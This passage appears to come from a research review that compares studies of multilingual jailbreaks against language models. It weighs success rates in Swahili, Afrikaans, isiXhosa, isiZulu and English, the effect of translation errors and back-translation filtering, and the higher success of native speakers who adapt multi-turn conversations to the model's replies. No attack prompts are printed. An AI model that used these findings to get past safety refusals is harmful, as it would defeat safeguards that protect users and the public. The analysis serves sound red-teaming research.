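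Li and colleagues found that a version of Vicuna 7B was much more vulnerable in Swahili (92.1%) than in English (51.2%). Deng and colleagues found the reverse in nearly the same model, with 41.0% in Swahili and 57.1% in English, and 53% of the Swahili responses were invalid. Li and colleagues' questions include milder subjects, such as political campaigning, but that alone would not reverse the order of the languages. Both studies had a separate label for irrelevant responses, and Li and colleagues most likely used it less often. The lower Swahili figure seems more credible because small models often fail to answer in low-resource languages.

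### Translation errors

An attack can fail because of a bad translation even if the model understands the language well. Yong and colleagues found that, given a request for a hacking script, GPT-4 sometimes interpreted "script" as the script of a play. An answer about theatre is harmless, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 would refuse the intended request. Yong and colleagues did not investigate how many unclear responses came from translation errors and how many from GPT-4's limited command of the language.

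Researchers usually check translations by translating them back into English and comparing the result with the original. Li and colleagues discarded a question if the match was poor in any language, which removed about half. Marx and Dunaiski were stricter and kept only about 15% of the single questions. Filtering reduces translation errors, but the remaining questions are probably simpler than average, and success rates on them may not apply to the rest.

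Translation quality made little difference on GPT-3.5 when questions were asked without a template. When Deng and colleagues replaced the native speakers' translations with Google's, the average rate of unsafe responses rose from 10.2% to 11.2%. Only three of the nine languages in that average are low-resource, so it could hide a larger effect in those three.

Marx and Dunaiski argue that translation quality is the critical factor in low-resource languages. In their automated conversations, success rates correlated with translation quality at 0.87 to 0.92. Correlations that high for yes-or-no outcomes suggest that they compared averages for whole languages, of which they had only four. Google Translate also did best in Afrikaans, which the models may understand better than the other languages because it is closely related to Dutch. The correlations therefore can't separate the effect of translation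 quality from that of the models' comprehension.

They also asked native speakers to correct the opening message and then continue the conversation themselves, adapting to the model's responses.

| Language | Machine translation | Native speakers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
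| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |

The English results undermine that argument. For English, the "machine translation" column gives the original conversations, yet people still raised the success rate by 15.3 points, more than in isiXhosa or isiZulu. Adapting to the model's responses could therefore explain most of the gains. The human and automated rates also aren't directly comparable, because the automated rates cover all seven models and the native speakers tested only three, leaving out Claude 3.5 Haiku. Individual skill mattered too, with success rates ranging from 29% to 79% among the three isiZulu speakers.
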